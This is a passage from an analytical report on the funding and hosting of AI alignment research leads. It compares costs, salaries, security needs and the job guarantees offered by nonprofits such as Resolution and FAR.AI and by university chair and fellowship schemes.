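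An independent host is at a disadvantage with models that a company has not released, or has released only to selected users. Resolution expects some of the strongest models to stay out of general use for significant periods, and thinks companies may refuse to share them with independent organisations that haven't invested heavily in security. A company might also be unable to share a model if someone else, presumably a government, helps decide who gets it.

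Security therefore becomes something the host supplies, as a university supplies a licensed animal house. It costs much the same for a small team as for a large one, so Resolution argues that a big organisation can spread the cost over many lines of research. Suppose a host needs one security engineer at $346,000 a year, plus 20% for payroll taxes and benefits. That is about $104,000 per person per year for a team of four, and about $7,000 for an organisation of 60. These engineers are also hard to hire, because nonprofits compete for them with AI companies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's published writing on hiring, reports that nearly half of the AI company jobs on one career-advice site's board required information security skills.

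A host can't honestly promise a lead access to an unreleased model, because the company that owns the model decides who gets it. The host can promise to meet the company's security terms, cover the expense, apply on her behalf and tell her at once if the access ends. How much that is worth depends on her agenda. A mathematician working on proofs could manage for years with public models. Meeting the security terms would not be nearly enough for research on how safety techniques work inside a commercial product. The hiring managers, research leads and funders interviewed for MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* said this was impossible to study outside the leading companies.

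### Time, authority, administration and the right to leave

At a nonprofit or a company, fundraising, hiring, mentoring and urgent requests take up a research lead's time, rather than lecturing. Mentoring could easily become the largest of these duties, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, many of them junior and in need of supervision. Deadlines can also come from outside. FAR.AI, which tests new AI models for weaknesses, reports finding major problems in one Anthropic model on the day of its release. That work is valuable, but a lead with a three-year theoretical project would want a promise that the host won't call on her for every release. A guarantee of 75% research time would need to list these duties, because a clause about teaching would not cover them.

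The ERC letter's terms on authority would need few changes for an alignment researcher. Its terms on publication would need one exception, because some alignment results could help people misuse AI. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after a review for dangerous uses. A host that wants such a review should specify who conducts it and how long it can take, or the review could become a way to suppress an inconvenient paper.

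Administration covers payroll, visas, cloud accounts and contracts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that organisations can hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but that experienced heads of operations who also understand AI safety are scarce, and that lacking one can stop an organisation growing. A lead could reasonably ask who does this work now. If another researcher does it in his spare time, she will probably end up doing some of it herself.

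The right to leave is in some ways easier to grant in alignment than in biology. A lead can move her code and data in an afternoon, and she may have no microscope to buy from her old host. But a company's permission to use a restricted model presumably belongs to the host that signed for it, so a lead who moved could lose access to the model her project depended on. Her new host would need to negotiate its own access, and her funder would need to agree in advance that she can take unspent money with her.

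### What a lead with three staff costs

FAR.AI advertises $120,000 to $190,000 a year for research scientists, though this range may be slightly out of date because the advertisement describes work on 2025 models as recent. In September 2026, Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* listed $236,000 at level 3 and $346,000 at level 4, where strong researchers typically join, and $451,000 for someone who could lead a larger area of work.

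The table estimates the cost of employing the same four-person team for three years at FAR.AI's and Resolution's pay rates. At FAR.AI's rates, the lead earns $190,000 and each of her staff earns $155,000, the middle of the range. At Resolution's rates, the lead earns $451,000 and each of her staff earns $236,000. The FAR.AI estimate includes compute for two projects at a time at the Singapore fellowship's rate. The Resolution estimate includes $15,000 of compute a month for each person, the amount Anthropic's fellows get. The allowances for benefits, office costs and administration are assumptions.

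| Three-year cost | At FAR.AI's pay | At Resolution's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lead's salary | $570,000 | $1,353,000 |
| Three staff | $1,395,000 | $2,124,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits, at 20% | $393,000 | $695,000 |
| Compute | $720,000 | $2,160,000 |
| Office, travel and equipment, at $20,000 a person per year | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Administration, at 15% of the above | $498,000 | $986,000 |
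| **Total** | **$3,816,000** | **$7,558,000** |

Pay and benefits make up more than half of both budgets. Other employers pay as much as Resolution or more. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, advertises $250,000 to $450,000 in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and $286,000 to $503,000 in *Member of Technical Staff*, on another job board. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* lists $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity. A lead who offered an experienced engineer $155,000 would be paying roughly half the bottom of OpenAI's range, before equity.

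The compute figures are the least certain. At $3.99 an hour, $720,000 would keep about seven H100s running for three years, and $2,160,000 would keep about 21. Careful buyers might pay less, since Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median price of $1.60 an hour in autumn 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100 and some older models. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices earlier in the year. If prices were 40% higher for all three years, the smaller budget would grow by $288,000 and the larger by $864,000.

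A lead who wants AI systems to do much of the research would need far more money. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, which requires paying for a lot of model use. Neither budget covers that or a security engineer, who would add about $1.2 million over three years at the pay assumed above.

### Compared with an R00 and a Starting Grant

The R00's maximum of $747,000 is about a fifth of the cheaper alignment budget and a tenth of the more expensive one. The university's contribution narrows the gap. With the example $600,000 startup package from earlier and 70% of a $120,000 salary plus benefits, the R00 and the host together provide about $1.7 million.

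The ERC Starting Grant in the earlier example paid for a team of about the same size at €300,000 a year, or about $360,000 at $1.20 per euro. The alignment team would cost about $1.3 million a year at FAR.AI's pay and $2.5 million at Resolution's.

Most of the difference is in staff costs. A doctoral student costs the ERC project €50,000 a year, while a FAR.AI research scientist costs about $186,000 with benefits. If the alignment lead earned $120,000 before benefits and employed three postdocs at $85,000 each including benefits, the cheaper budget would fall from $3.8 million to about $2.5 million, and compute would cost almost as much as the postdocs.

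The host could fund only part of this, as an R00 host does, by guaranteeing the lead's own pay and some startup money. Three years of her salary and benefits, plus a year of compute for the team, would cost $924,000 at FAR.AI's pay and $2.3 million at Resolution's. Outside grants would cover the rest. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $50,000 to $5 million, so one large grant could have covered the remainder at FAR.AI's rates, but the lead would probably have needed two at Resolution's.

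### What the promise would let a lead do

Schmidt Sciences argues that companies have weaker incentives to pay for basic safety research than for better products, especially when the benefits are spread widely or take years to arrive. Resolution's founders go further, arguing that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that someone who joins a company to try a different one will find it hard to avoid being drawn into urgent work. The founders have an interest in this argument because it explains why they set up their own organisation, but the deadlines inside companies make it plausible.

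Philanthropic funders steer research too. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites, and warned that it would set a high bar for three, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't a ranking by importance. A lead with her own seed money could start on one of the three high-bar areas and apply for a grant once she had results.

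That matters because funders and employers want to see evidence first. *Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher* explains that a researcher seeking a job or grant needs proof of ability that others can easily assess, and has to produce it while paying rent. But a guaranteed budget protects a bad agenda as well as a good one, and a funder may be right to set a high bar. A host that makes the promise is betting on its own judgement of the lead, as a university does when it hires an assistant professor.

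For someone who works alone on theory, a host may add little beyond a steadier income. The self-employed researcher with $90,000 a year chose his own questions without a host, and each grant application took him about a day to write.

The argument for a host is stronger for a researcher who needs staff. On an individual grant, she would have to become an employer herself or pay collaborators as contractors, and few good engineers would leave a salaried job for that. FAR.AI employs its US staff directly and its other staff through an employer of record, a firm that legally employs people on another organisation's behalf. A researcher leading a project can also get some of this support from a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money for projects without their own legal entity. Meridian, in Cambridge, offers fiscal sponsorship to researchers with no university or nonprofit affiliation,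 according to its *AI Safety Research Accelerator*.

A lead with assured money could also disagree with the people who fund her. Coefficient Giving is a very large funder in this field. One of its grantmakers expected it to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, and wrote in a reply to a commenter that money from other sources was scarcer (lukeprog 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports early-stage researchers outside major institutions, justifies its existence partly by arguing that the field needs funders independent of the AI companies. Resolution's founders gave "We might need to yell" as a reason for staying outside those companies.

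The protection depends on the host's own finances. If one donor provides nearly all of a nonprofit's income, a lead who publishes a result the donor dislikes still risks losing her funding. Several donors make the promise more credible. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and a fund that an AI industry body supports. Cash reserves would help even more, and a lead can ask how many months of salaries the host could pay if its biggest donor left.

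### Short forecasts and long promises

Many people in the field expect AI to change their work completely within a few years. According to lukeprog, a growing number of staff at leading AI companies expect full automation of AI research and development in the next year or two. Benjamin Todd's career advice, as Qureshi summarises it, includes a plan for moving into AI risk work within months. If these forecasts are right, a promise about year six is worth little, and negotiating it takes time away from research.

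The size of this effect depends on how long the promise lasts. Suppose a host thinks that, after the first year, AI progress has a 20% chance each year of making the lead's agenda obsolete.

| Length of promise | Expected useful years | Share of the promise that is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.4 | 81% |
| 5 years | 3.4 | 67% |
| 7 years | 4.0 | 56% |

A host with these expectations has good reason to refuse a seven-year commitment on the British model, but little reason to refuse a three-year one. Even if the lead's agenda had a 50% chance of becoming obsolete each year, a three-year promise would keep 58% of its value. This figure is also based on the lead being useless once her agenda is obsolete, though she could probably find a new one.

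Resolution believes that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, yet it still advertises salaried posts with pension contributions. But its founding team includes Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had earlier given up tenure to work on alignment, so a lasting job evidently mattered less to him than the work. Leads with children or visa concerns may value a lasting job more.

### A shortage of leads or a shortage of hosts

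A host commitment is useless if there is nobody to take it up. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others. Even well-funded organisations could take on few juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many before the quality drops. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also found that the hardest people to find were those who could own and lead work independently. Resolution's founders agree that experienced researchers for founding teams are scarce, and admit that their hiring may make the shortage worse.

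This is probably the most serious objection, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concluded that the evidence that leaders and founders are hard to find was anecdotal, with no systematic data either way, though its author thought the field probably did need more of them. The interviews were also with people who already run or fund organisations, who would seldom meet a capable researcher who had left the field because nobody would host her research agenda.

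Some of the same sources point to a shortage of posts. MATS Research heard that headcount limits kept a few larger organisations from hiring, although they clearly had the capacity to grow. Resolution does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship, and its founders have asked for ideas on how to create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. The field trains thousands of fellows a year and employs senior leads, but it has few dependable jobs for people moving from one to the other, the kind of transition a K99 supports.

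The number of leads may also respond to what hosts and funders offer. Much of Coefficient Giving's recent success in creating new organisations came from looking for founders outside its usual networks, and lukeprog believes more staff time spent searching would produce more founders. Better terms might likewise attract some people, particularly academics who would otherwise have to give up a secure job. But it would take years to train a senior researcher from scratch, and a better contract can't shorten that by much.

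A funder could test which shortage matters more by counting the applicants whose agenda it wanted to support but who had no organisation able to employ them, and the hosts that had money for a lead but couldn't find one. Neither number seems to be public.

### Changing direction

Commitments also make it harder to drop a line of research. FAR.AI explores many directions and expands only those that show promise, which would be difficult if it had promised every lead three years and three staff. Funders want the same freedom. As its forecasts shortened, Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals to focus on creating new organisations. MATS Research's interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, so a host that guaranteed a team in 2026 might be paying in 2029 for work that a model could do.

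A host can make promises to the lead without committing to her first project. An R00 holder can abandon a failed experiment without losing her post. An alignment host could likewise guarantee the lead's pay and authority for three years, and her staff's jobs for one year at a time. The one-year terms would make it harder for her to recruit engineers with other options, but they would let the host change the size of her team. Frequent changes of priority also have drawbacks, and Schmidt Sciences explicitly wants safety research that will not become obsolete as the technology changes.

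Funders could also do harm by making these commitments a condition of their grants. The British fellowship rule led universities to screen applicants and support only a few. In alignment, requiring every host to guarantee three years of salary, a seed grant and secure access to restricted models would probably exclude most small nonprofits. Resolution's founders already worry that large organisations have an advantage in raising money, and such a rule would increase it.

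Funders could avoid most of this by requiring only the promises that cost little: authority over the work, a named administrator and the right to move the grant. They could pay for the expensive promises themselves, for example by giving the host a reserve to be spent only on the lead's salary if her other funding stops. At FAR.AI's pay, a one-year reserve would be $228,000 including benefits, about 6% of the team's three-year cost.

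## Can universities host new alignment research leads?

An alignment researcher hired as an assistant professor gets most of the host commitment without a special scheme, because it comes with the job. The hard part is getting the job. Most outside money for alignment work at universities goes to people who already have a post or an offer, and very little of it pays a university to create a post.

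### How many professors work on alignment

Nobody seems to have published a count of alignment faculty. A rough substitute is *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, a list for prospective doctoral students from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It had just under 60 entries in early 2025, including Martin Wattenberg at Harvard and David Bau at Northeastern, who study how neural networks work internally. So the list covers people whose research is useful for alignment, and probably few of them hold posts that a department set aside for it.

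The count also depends heavily on the definition. Stanford's *Our People* lists professors of aeronautics and management science among the affiliates of the university's Center for AI Safety. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford are among the biggest producers of AI safety articles, but they are also big producers of AI articles in general.

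Groups devoted to alignment are small. New York University's Alignment Research Group has three faculty leaders, two of them assistant professors. In July 2026 Microsoft gave the group $25,000 in unrestricted funding, according to NYU (2026). That would cover about three and a half months of a postdoc who costs $85,000 a year.

Alumni of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) have also become professors at other universities. The alumni on CHAI's *People* include Dorsa Sadigh, who became an assistant professor at Stanford, and Alex Turner, who went to Google DeepMind.

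### Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

Canada's federal government funds chairs to recruit and keep AI professors, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) administers them. In May 2026 CIFAR appointed 22 new chairs and renewed 20, at a cost of C$24 million (Davidson 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). That averages about C$571,000 each, or C$114,000 a year over a five-year term. The first chairs could receive up to C$1 million (Davidson 2019, *CIFAR expands Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program to 46*).

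The chairs cover every kind of AI research, including drug discovery and robotics. But the 143 holders include several people known for safety work, such as David Krueger at the University of Montreal and David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto.

The university provides the professorship, with its salary, office and students. CIFAR pays for research, so a new professor can start with a postdoc or a couple of doctoral students before winning any other grant. Each chair also belongs to one of three national AI institutes.

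She can also change direction without asking a funder's permission. *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), by ISED, the federal department that oversees the scheme, found that flexible five-year funding let chairs move quickly into new topics, citing AI safety as an example. In its survey, 85% of chairs counted the freedom to recruit researchers and students among the programme's main benefits, and 42% thought their research would not have happened without the funding.

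The evaluation also found that 61% of chairholders had considered a research post abroad. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the scheme keeps people in Canada, because chairholders have good reason to praise their own funding and the survey could not reach researchers who turned down a chair and left.

The programme's current funding ends in 2031. CIFAR and the institutes asked the government for another C$186 million to extend it to 2036, but the government did not immediately agree, according to The Logic, a Canadian news site. The national strategy that followed raises the number of chairs to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. If the money ran out, chairholders would lose their research budgets but keep their jobs as professors.

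### The ELLIS Institute Tübingen

The Hector Foundation is giving €100 million over ten years to a new host in southwestern Germany, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and the state of Baden-Württemberg is adding €25 million, a building and administration, according to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*. After the first four PIs arrived in 2023, Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows* reported that the institute planned to recruit up to 15. If it filled every post, the €125 million would provide about €830,000 per PI per year before the institute's central costs, compared with the €300,000 a year that an ERC Starting Grant pays.

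ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows* offers PIs six years with full academic freedom, no teaching, and money for staff, equipment and running costs. The call is open to all areas of machine learning, so an alignment researcher can apply but competes with applicants from every other area.

ELLIS Institute Tübingen can't offer permanent posts by itself because its own funding is time-limited. However, its PIs can hold a joint appointment at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has a tenure-track option, and outstanding senior candidates can become professors at the University of Tübingen. Two PIs who joined in 2025, Konstantin Rusch and Shiwei Liu, also became independent group leaders at the Max Planck institute, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators to join ELLIS Institute Tübingen in 2025*.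 The ELLIS institute has offered an administrator a ten-year initial contract, longer than its scientists get, according to its *Administrative Staff Member (m/f/d)*.

The University of Tübingen has advertised a less generous but safer post in the same town, *Early Career Research Group Leader for Machine Learning in Science*. The group leader also gets six years, with an evaluation after three, but is paid on the public scale and gets funding for one doctoral student plus start-up and running costs. If her final evaluation is positive, the university guarantees her a permanent job as a staff scientist, one pay grade lower and with a regular teaching load that would take up much of her research time. An ELLIS PI who wasn't offered tenure at the Max Planck institute would have no such guarantee.

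### AI2050 fellowships

Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme funds individual researchers and leaves other support to their employers. Its early-career fellowships are for postdocs and faculty without tenure, according to Schmidt Futures, and the 19 fellows chosen in 2024 could each receive up to $300,000 over two years. For the 2025 cohort, Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced more than $18 million over three years for 21 early-career and seven senior fellows, but did not give individual amounts. Fellows with exceptional needs can seek extra money for computing.

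Universities had already decided to hire 18 of the 21 early-career fellows as assistant professors. Fifteen had started, and three were about to start at Harvard, New York University and MIT. The other three fellows were an associate professor, a research fellow at Oxford and Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR.AI. Many of the fellows don't work on alignment, because the programme covers anything that might help AI benefit humanity.

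At $150,000 a year, the earlier fellowships would have covered either a postdoc and some travel or one compute-heavy project, which would use $120,000 a year at the Singapore fellowship's rate of $10,000 a month. The host has to supply the fellow's salary, startup package, students and next job.

Smaller grants show the same pattern. In February 2026 CIFAR funded four Canadian projects under the UK-led Alignment Project, at C$165,000 each for one year, plus compute and expert support. Three of the four recipients already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*), and the fourth was a professor at Toronto. FAR.AI passes on money from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant to academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it can consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, which rules out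 a new lead whom no such expert knows.

### What universities supply well

A tenured professor can pursue an alignment agenda for twenty years after it goes out of fashion, and neither a nonprofit with three years of reserves nor a company can credibly promise that freedom. Some people don't need it, like the mathematician who gave up tenure to help found Resolution. But a lead who publishes results that embarrass a funder or an AI company is safer if neither of them pays the lead's salary.

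Universities also give research leads students to supervise. The 129 Canadian chairs supervised 310 students who graduated in 2023–24, or about 2.4 per chair, according to ISED. Doctoral students cost far less than research staff, and faculty can get funding that other leads can't. The Future of Life Institute, for example, offers professors funding for graduate students and postdocs who work on existential safety.

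Foreign researchers need a sponsor who knows the immigration system, and large universities employ people for this. Imperial College London's *About the Programme* promises fellows in its Schmidt-funded AI in science scheme help with visas, travel and finding housing. A nonprofit with eight staff can hire a lawyer to help with visas, but would have to learn the process for each new country.

### Compute, pay and slow hiring

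Most of Canada's dedicated computing project for AI researchers ran one to two years late. The organisers chose the systems 21 months after their mid-2023 target, and the process for allocating computing time was 18 months late. ISED blames procurement, limited equipment and disagreements over how to share out the processors. A new lead who had planned her first experiments around those machines would have lost about a third of a five-year term. Cloud credits would have let her start without waiting, but universities rarely have the budget to buy them on the scale alignment work needs.

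Pay is harder to fix, because universities set it by department and public pay scale. An assistant professor on the $120,000 assumed for the R00 example would earn about half what Resolution offered a level 3 researcher in September 2026. According to Canada's 2026 strategy, other countries are trying to attract the same people with higher pay, advanced compute and faster immigration.

Some professors get around this by working part-time for a company. CIFAR's list of chairs shows that Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto is also affiliated with Anthropic, and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia with Google DeepMind. Such arrangements can presumably bring better pay and closer contact with the strongest models, but they take up time and weaken the independence that makes a university post attractive.

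Hiring is slow even at a well-funded institute. ELLIS Institute Tübingen advertised its posts on 17 October 2025 and scheduled final decisions for April 2026 (*Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows*, 2025). The University of Manitoba allows the holder of an AI chair it advertised up to twelve months between accepting the award and starting work. A lead who waited six months for a decision and then took the full twelve months to start would begin eighteen months after the advertisement. If she missed the deadline, or a hiring freeze closed the search, she could easily wait another year.

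### The indirect-cost gap

Most philanthropic funders of alignment pay a university much less for overheads than a government funder would. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact with each other and with groups of people, caps overheads at 10% of direct costs (*Research Grants 2025*, 2025). It also does not pay staff for teaching. Its grants have ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000. A university would receive about £13,600 for overheads on the median grant, but would charge £75,000 for the same work at a 55% rate.

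Schmidt Sciences instead applies its limit to the whole award, so a $1 million award can include up to $100,000 for indirect costs (*The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda*, 2026). The table shows how $1 million is split under different rules at a university whose full indirect cost rate is 55%, if it charges that rate on all direct costs.

| Funder's rule | For the research | Paid to the university | University's full charge | Gap |
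|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of direct costs (Cooperative AI Foundation) | $909,000 | $91,000 | $500,000 | $409,000 |
| 10% of the award (Schmidt Sciences) | $900,000 | $100,000 | $495,000 | $395,000 |
| 25% of direct costs (ERC) | $800,000 | $200,000 | $440,000 | $240,000 |
| Full rate (a typical NIH grant) | $645,000 | $355,000 | $355,000 | $0 |

Schmidt Sciences' cap on overhead leaves a researcher $900,000 to spend from a $1 million grant, compared with $645,000 if the university took its usual share. The university then receives $395,000 less than it would usually charge on $900,000 of research, and someone has to cover the shortfall.

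The simplest outcome is that the university covers the loss from the same tuition, endowment and fundraising income that covers its other research losses. This would cost it about $132,000 a year over a three-year grant. The three-year total is two-thirds of the $600,000 startup package in the earlier example, though an offer letter would not mention it.

Alternatively, the university could move some costs into the research budget, where the cap doesn't apply. If it charges $60,000 of an administrator's salary directly to the grant, and the funder agrees, the researcher has $840,000 left for her own work and the gap falls to about $302,000. Her research money has then covered part of the gap. A department could also take the money out of her startup package, or the research office could refuse to submit the application. There seems to be no public count of grants that universities turned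 down for this reason.

The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests, because a university's rate is an average that includes the cost of running chemistry buildings and animal facilities. An alignment group mostly needs desks, payroll and someone to read contracts. If those cost the university 20% of direct spending, the project above would cost it $180,000 and the gap would be $80,000. A funder can fairly argue that it shouldn't pay for labs the project doesn't use. The university can answer that it has to pay for the accounts office and the building regardless of the project, and that if every funder capped its share at 10%, nobody would be left to pay for them.

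A dean can accept one grant with capped overhead as a favour to a promising hire. But if five leads each brought a $1 million grant on those terms, the university would collect nearly $2 million less than at its full rate, and it might then prefer a professor who brings in NIH money. Before signing, a candidate would be wise to ask whether the university accepts grants with a 10% overhead rate and who makes up the difference.

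### What funders ask for in return

Unlike NIH, no funder of alignment work appears to require a startup package or a lasting post. The Cooperative AI Foundation doesn't require its grantees to have a host. Its early-career track pays up to £100,000 for a project of up to twelve months carried out mainly by one person. It assesses whether the grant would help that person's career, but sets no requirements for an employer. Schmidt Sciences lets junior faculty apply to its trustworthy AI programme if they can show they are able to deliver. CIFAR doesn't mention a minimum salary or startup package in its public description of its chairs, though its agreements with universities may include further terms.

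General schemes for recruiting professors do require more. Canada Research Chairs, another federal programme, requires its holders to work full-time for the host. Under Canada's newer Impact+ scheme, universities receive C$500,000 or C$1 million a year for eight years for each chair (University Affairs, *Feds launch $1.7 billion international talent attraction program*). Up to 25% of this can go to indirect costs, according to the listings site Opportunities for Youth (2026). The Canada Foundation for Innovation's *Canada Impact+ Research Infrastructure Fund* allocates the host another C$4 million per chair for infrastructure. A university that wins a chair can also nominate an early-career researcher from abroad, but only for a tenure-track post, and it must commit to meeting the researcher's infrastructure needs. For its own AI chair, Manitoba offers a tenured job and a startup package.

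Grant size explains much of the difference. A university will promise more for C$8 million than for a one-year grant of £100,000 on which it expects to lose money.

Without such a condition, a department can shrink the startup package of a new hire who brings an alignment grant, which NIH's no-offset rule forbids. Open Philanthropy's offer to pay for new faculty to start a lab carried the same risk. A funder could easily copy the NIH rule by asking for the offer letter and a comparison with recent hires. But it would have to ask before the researcher accepts the job, and nearly all the 2025 AI2050 early-career fellows had already accepted theirs by the time they won their fellowships.

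## Can alignment nonprofits host new research leads?

A nonprofit can often hire a research lead faster than a university can, pay her more and let her choose her own staff. It is less able to promise that her job will exist in five years, because its own funding rarely lasts that long.

Resolution, which launched in June 2026 as Sequent, is probably the most ambitious recent example. It then won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, six weeks after their first conversation. Of this, $108 million is assured, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that researchers and AI systems can make progress on alignment together.

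### How long the money lasts

At its launch, Resolution aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By August it had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. A listing for operations staff on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes growth to more than 60 people in six months. That growth would use up the grant sooner.

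The earlier estimate for a four-person team at Resolution's pay was about $630,000 per person per year, including compute, office costs and administration. The table applies that figure to the whole organisation.

| Staff | Cost per year | $108 million lasts | $160 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $18.9 million | 5.7 years | 8.5 years |
| 40 | $25.2 million | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 60 | $37.8 million | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
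| 80 | $50.4 million | 2.1 years | 3.2 years |

The conditional $52 million gives staff less security than it seems to, because Resolution gets it only if it is hiring and using more compute, and so spending faster. The cost per person is also uncertain, since it is too high for operations staff paid $198,000 and probably too low for researchers who keep many AI systems working at once. The base must also cover a small budget for grants to other organisations. At 60 staff, Resolution would probably need another large grant by 2029 or 2030.

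### What a research director controls

Resolution has what it calls a federated structure. A handful of research directors each run an area, such as learning theory or game theory, with substantial autonomy over research direction, team culture and hiring. They report to Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution. Resolution aims to keep the focus and distinct cultures of small teams while sharing security, engineering and AI tools.

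The table compares a director's position with NIH's signs of independence.

| NIH's sign | A research director at Resolution | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Startup money for her own research | Works from the organisation's grant, with no published budget for each area | Unclear |
| Dedicated space | Shares an office and infrastructure with other teams | Partly |
| Power to hire | Controls hiring in her area | Yes |
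| Right to apply for grants | Resolution presents itself to funders as a single organisation | Unclear |
| Full standing | Runs a division and reports to the chief scientist | Yes |

Money matters much more than space to someone who works on a laptop and rented processors. Resolution has been looking for a chief operating officer whose work with Irving would include deciding how to divide its capital among research areas. So a director can choose whom to hire, but other people probably decide how many. An ERC grantee, by contrast, controls her own budget.

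Irving has given reasons to think he wouldn't underfund a small area to expand a successful one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that extra spending on a single area brings diminishing returns, and that even when superintelligence is almost here, people will probably still disagree about how soon it will arrive. He also thinks an area can be productive with only a few people. This is a sensible policy, but a director would be safer with a written minimum budget.

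Researchers below director level have less independence, and Resolution expects those below level 5 to own well-scoped projects rather than lead whole areas. Its pay scale goes up to $930,000. Staff get five weeks' paid holiday, health insurance, unlimited sick leave, visa sponsorship and a pension contribution of 4% of salary. The advertisement doesn't give a contract length, notice period or severance terms.

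### Places for people without a record

Resolution plans to hire only researchers who don't need substantial mentoring, which excludes many of the people a K99 is meant for. Its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and they regret it because they expect new ideas to become more valuable as AI takes over more routine work.

One answer to their request for ideas on postdoc-like posts is to fund the posts at universities. A two-year post at Resolution's level 3, with benefits and $15,000 of compute a month, would cost about $926,000. A two-year university postdoc with the same compute would cost about $530,000, assuming, as earlier, $85,000 a year before compute. Ten university posts would use about 5% of Resolution's assured money and little of its senior researchers' time. The university would have to provide the mentoring, and someone would have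 to make sure that a postdoc's agenda remained her own.

Resolution's Agent Foundations team already has a different plan. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that it will recruit experienced researchers first and hire interns and juniors later. If directors control hiring, Resolution could end up training new leads in some areas but not others.

### A team that outlived its host

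Agent foundations is the study of what it means, in mathematical terms, for something to have beliefs and goals, and how it can reason about a world that includes itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made this research a focus from 2013 and parted with the team doing it at the end of June 2024.

MIRI (2024) explained the decision in its newsletter that month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of its senior figures, had set up and sponsored the team. As AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time, and turned to other priorities. MIRI considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group whose restricted donations MIRI would manage, but decided against both. In a reply to readers, a MIRI staff member added that the leadership didn't have enough hope in the work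 to keep supporting it, though the staff member was glad it existed.

MIRI does not seem to have run short of money. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 and had not needed to raise money for some time. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, within its usual range, and wanted to hire more communications and governance staff in 2025.

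The decision disrupted the team's work before it took effect. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a team member describes losing much of the first half of 2024 to the decision process and then to grant and job applications. A little over a month after the job ended, the author had no funding and had opened a Patreon page for small donations. An umbrella group called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former members but raised relatively little, so they went back to applying separately.

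About two years after the split, the work has a host again at Resolution, where Gillen's new team of five includes Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski from the MIRI team. The researchers and their ideas survived losing their host, but the team had no shared employer in the meantime, and nobody knows what it would have produced with one.

A financial reserve would not have prevented the split, since MIRI had money and chose to spend it on other work. Severance would have helped more. At an illustrative salary of $150,000, a year's pay for five researchers would have cost about $900,000 with benefits, or 16% of MIRI's planned spending for the year. That is a lot for a small nonprofit to spend on research it no longer believes in, so the host has to promise severance in advance.

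The new host could come to share the old one's doubts. Gillen thinks this work, like most safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and Resolution thinks it may arrive within a few years. Resolution supports the team anyway because it is spreading its bets and hopes AI will speed up theoretical work. Those reasons are a better basis for hosting the team than the support of two senior colleagues, but all the directors still report to one person.

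Gillen writes that the team's decision to join Resolution is not an endorsement of everything it does, and he expects to disagree with other teams about priorities. He had worried that Resolution's work on automating research could also speed up general AI development, though his best guess is that Resolution will avoid work that does so. Resolution plans to publish some of the discussions on this subject. Few university departments would offer to publish such discussions with a new professor, though few professors would need them to.

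### Giving up tenure

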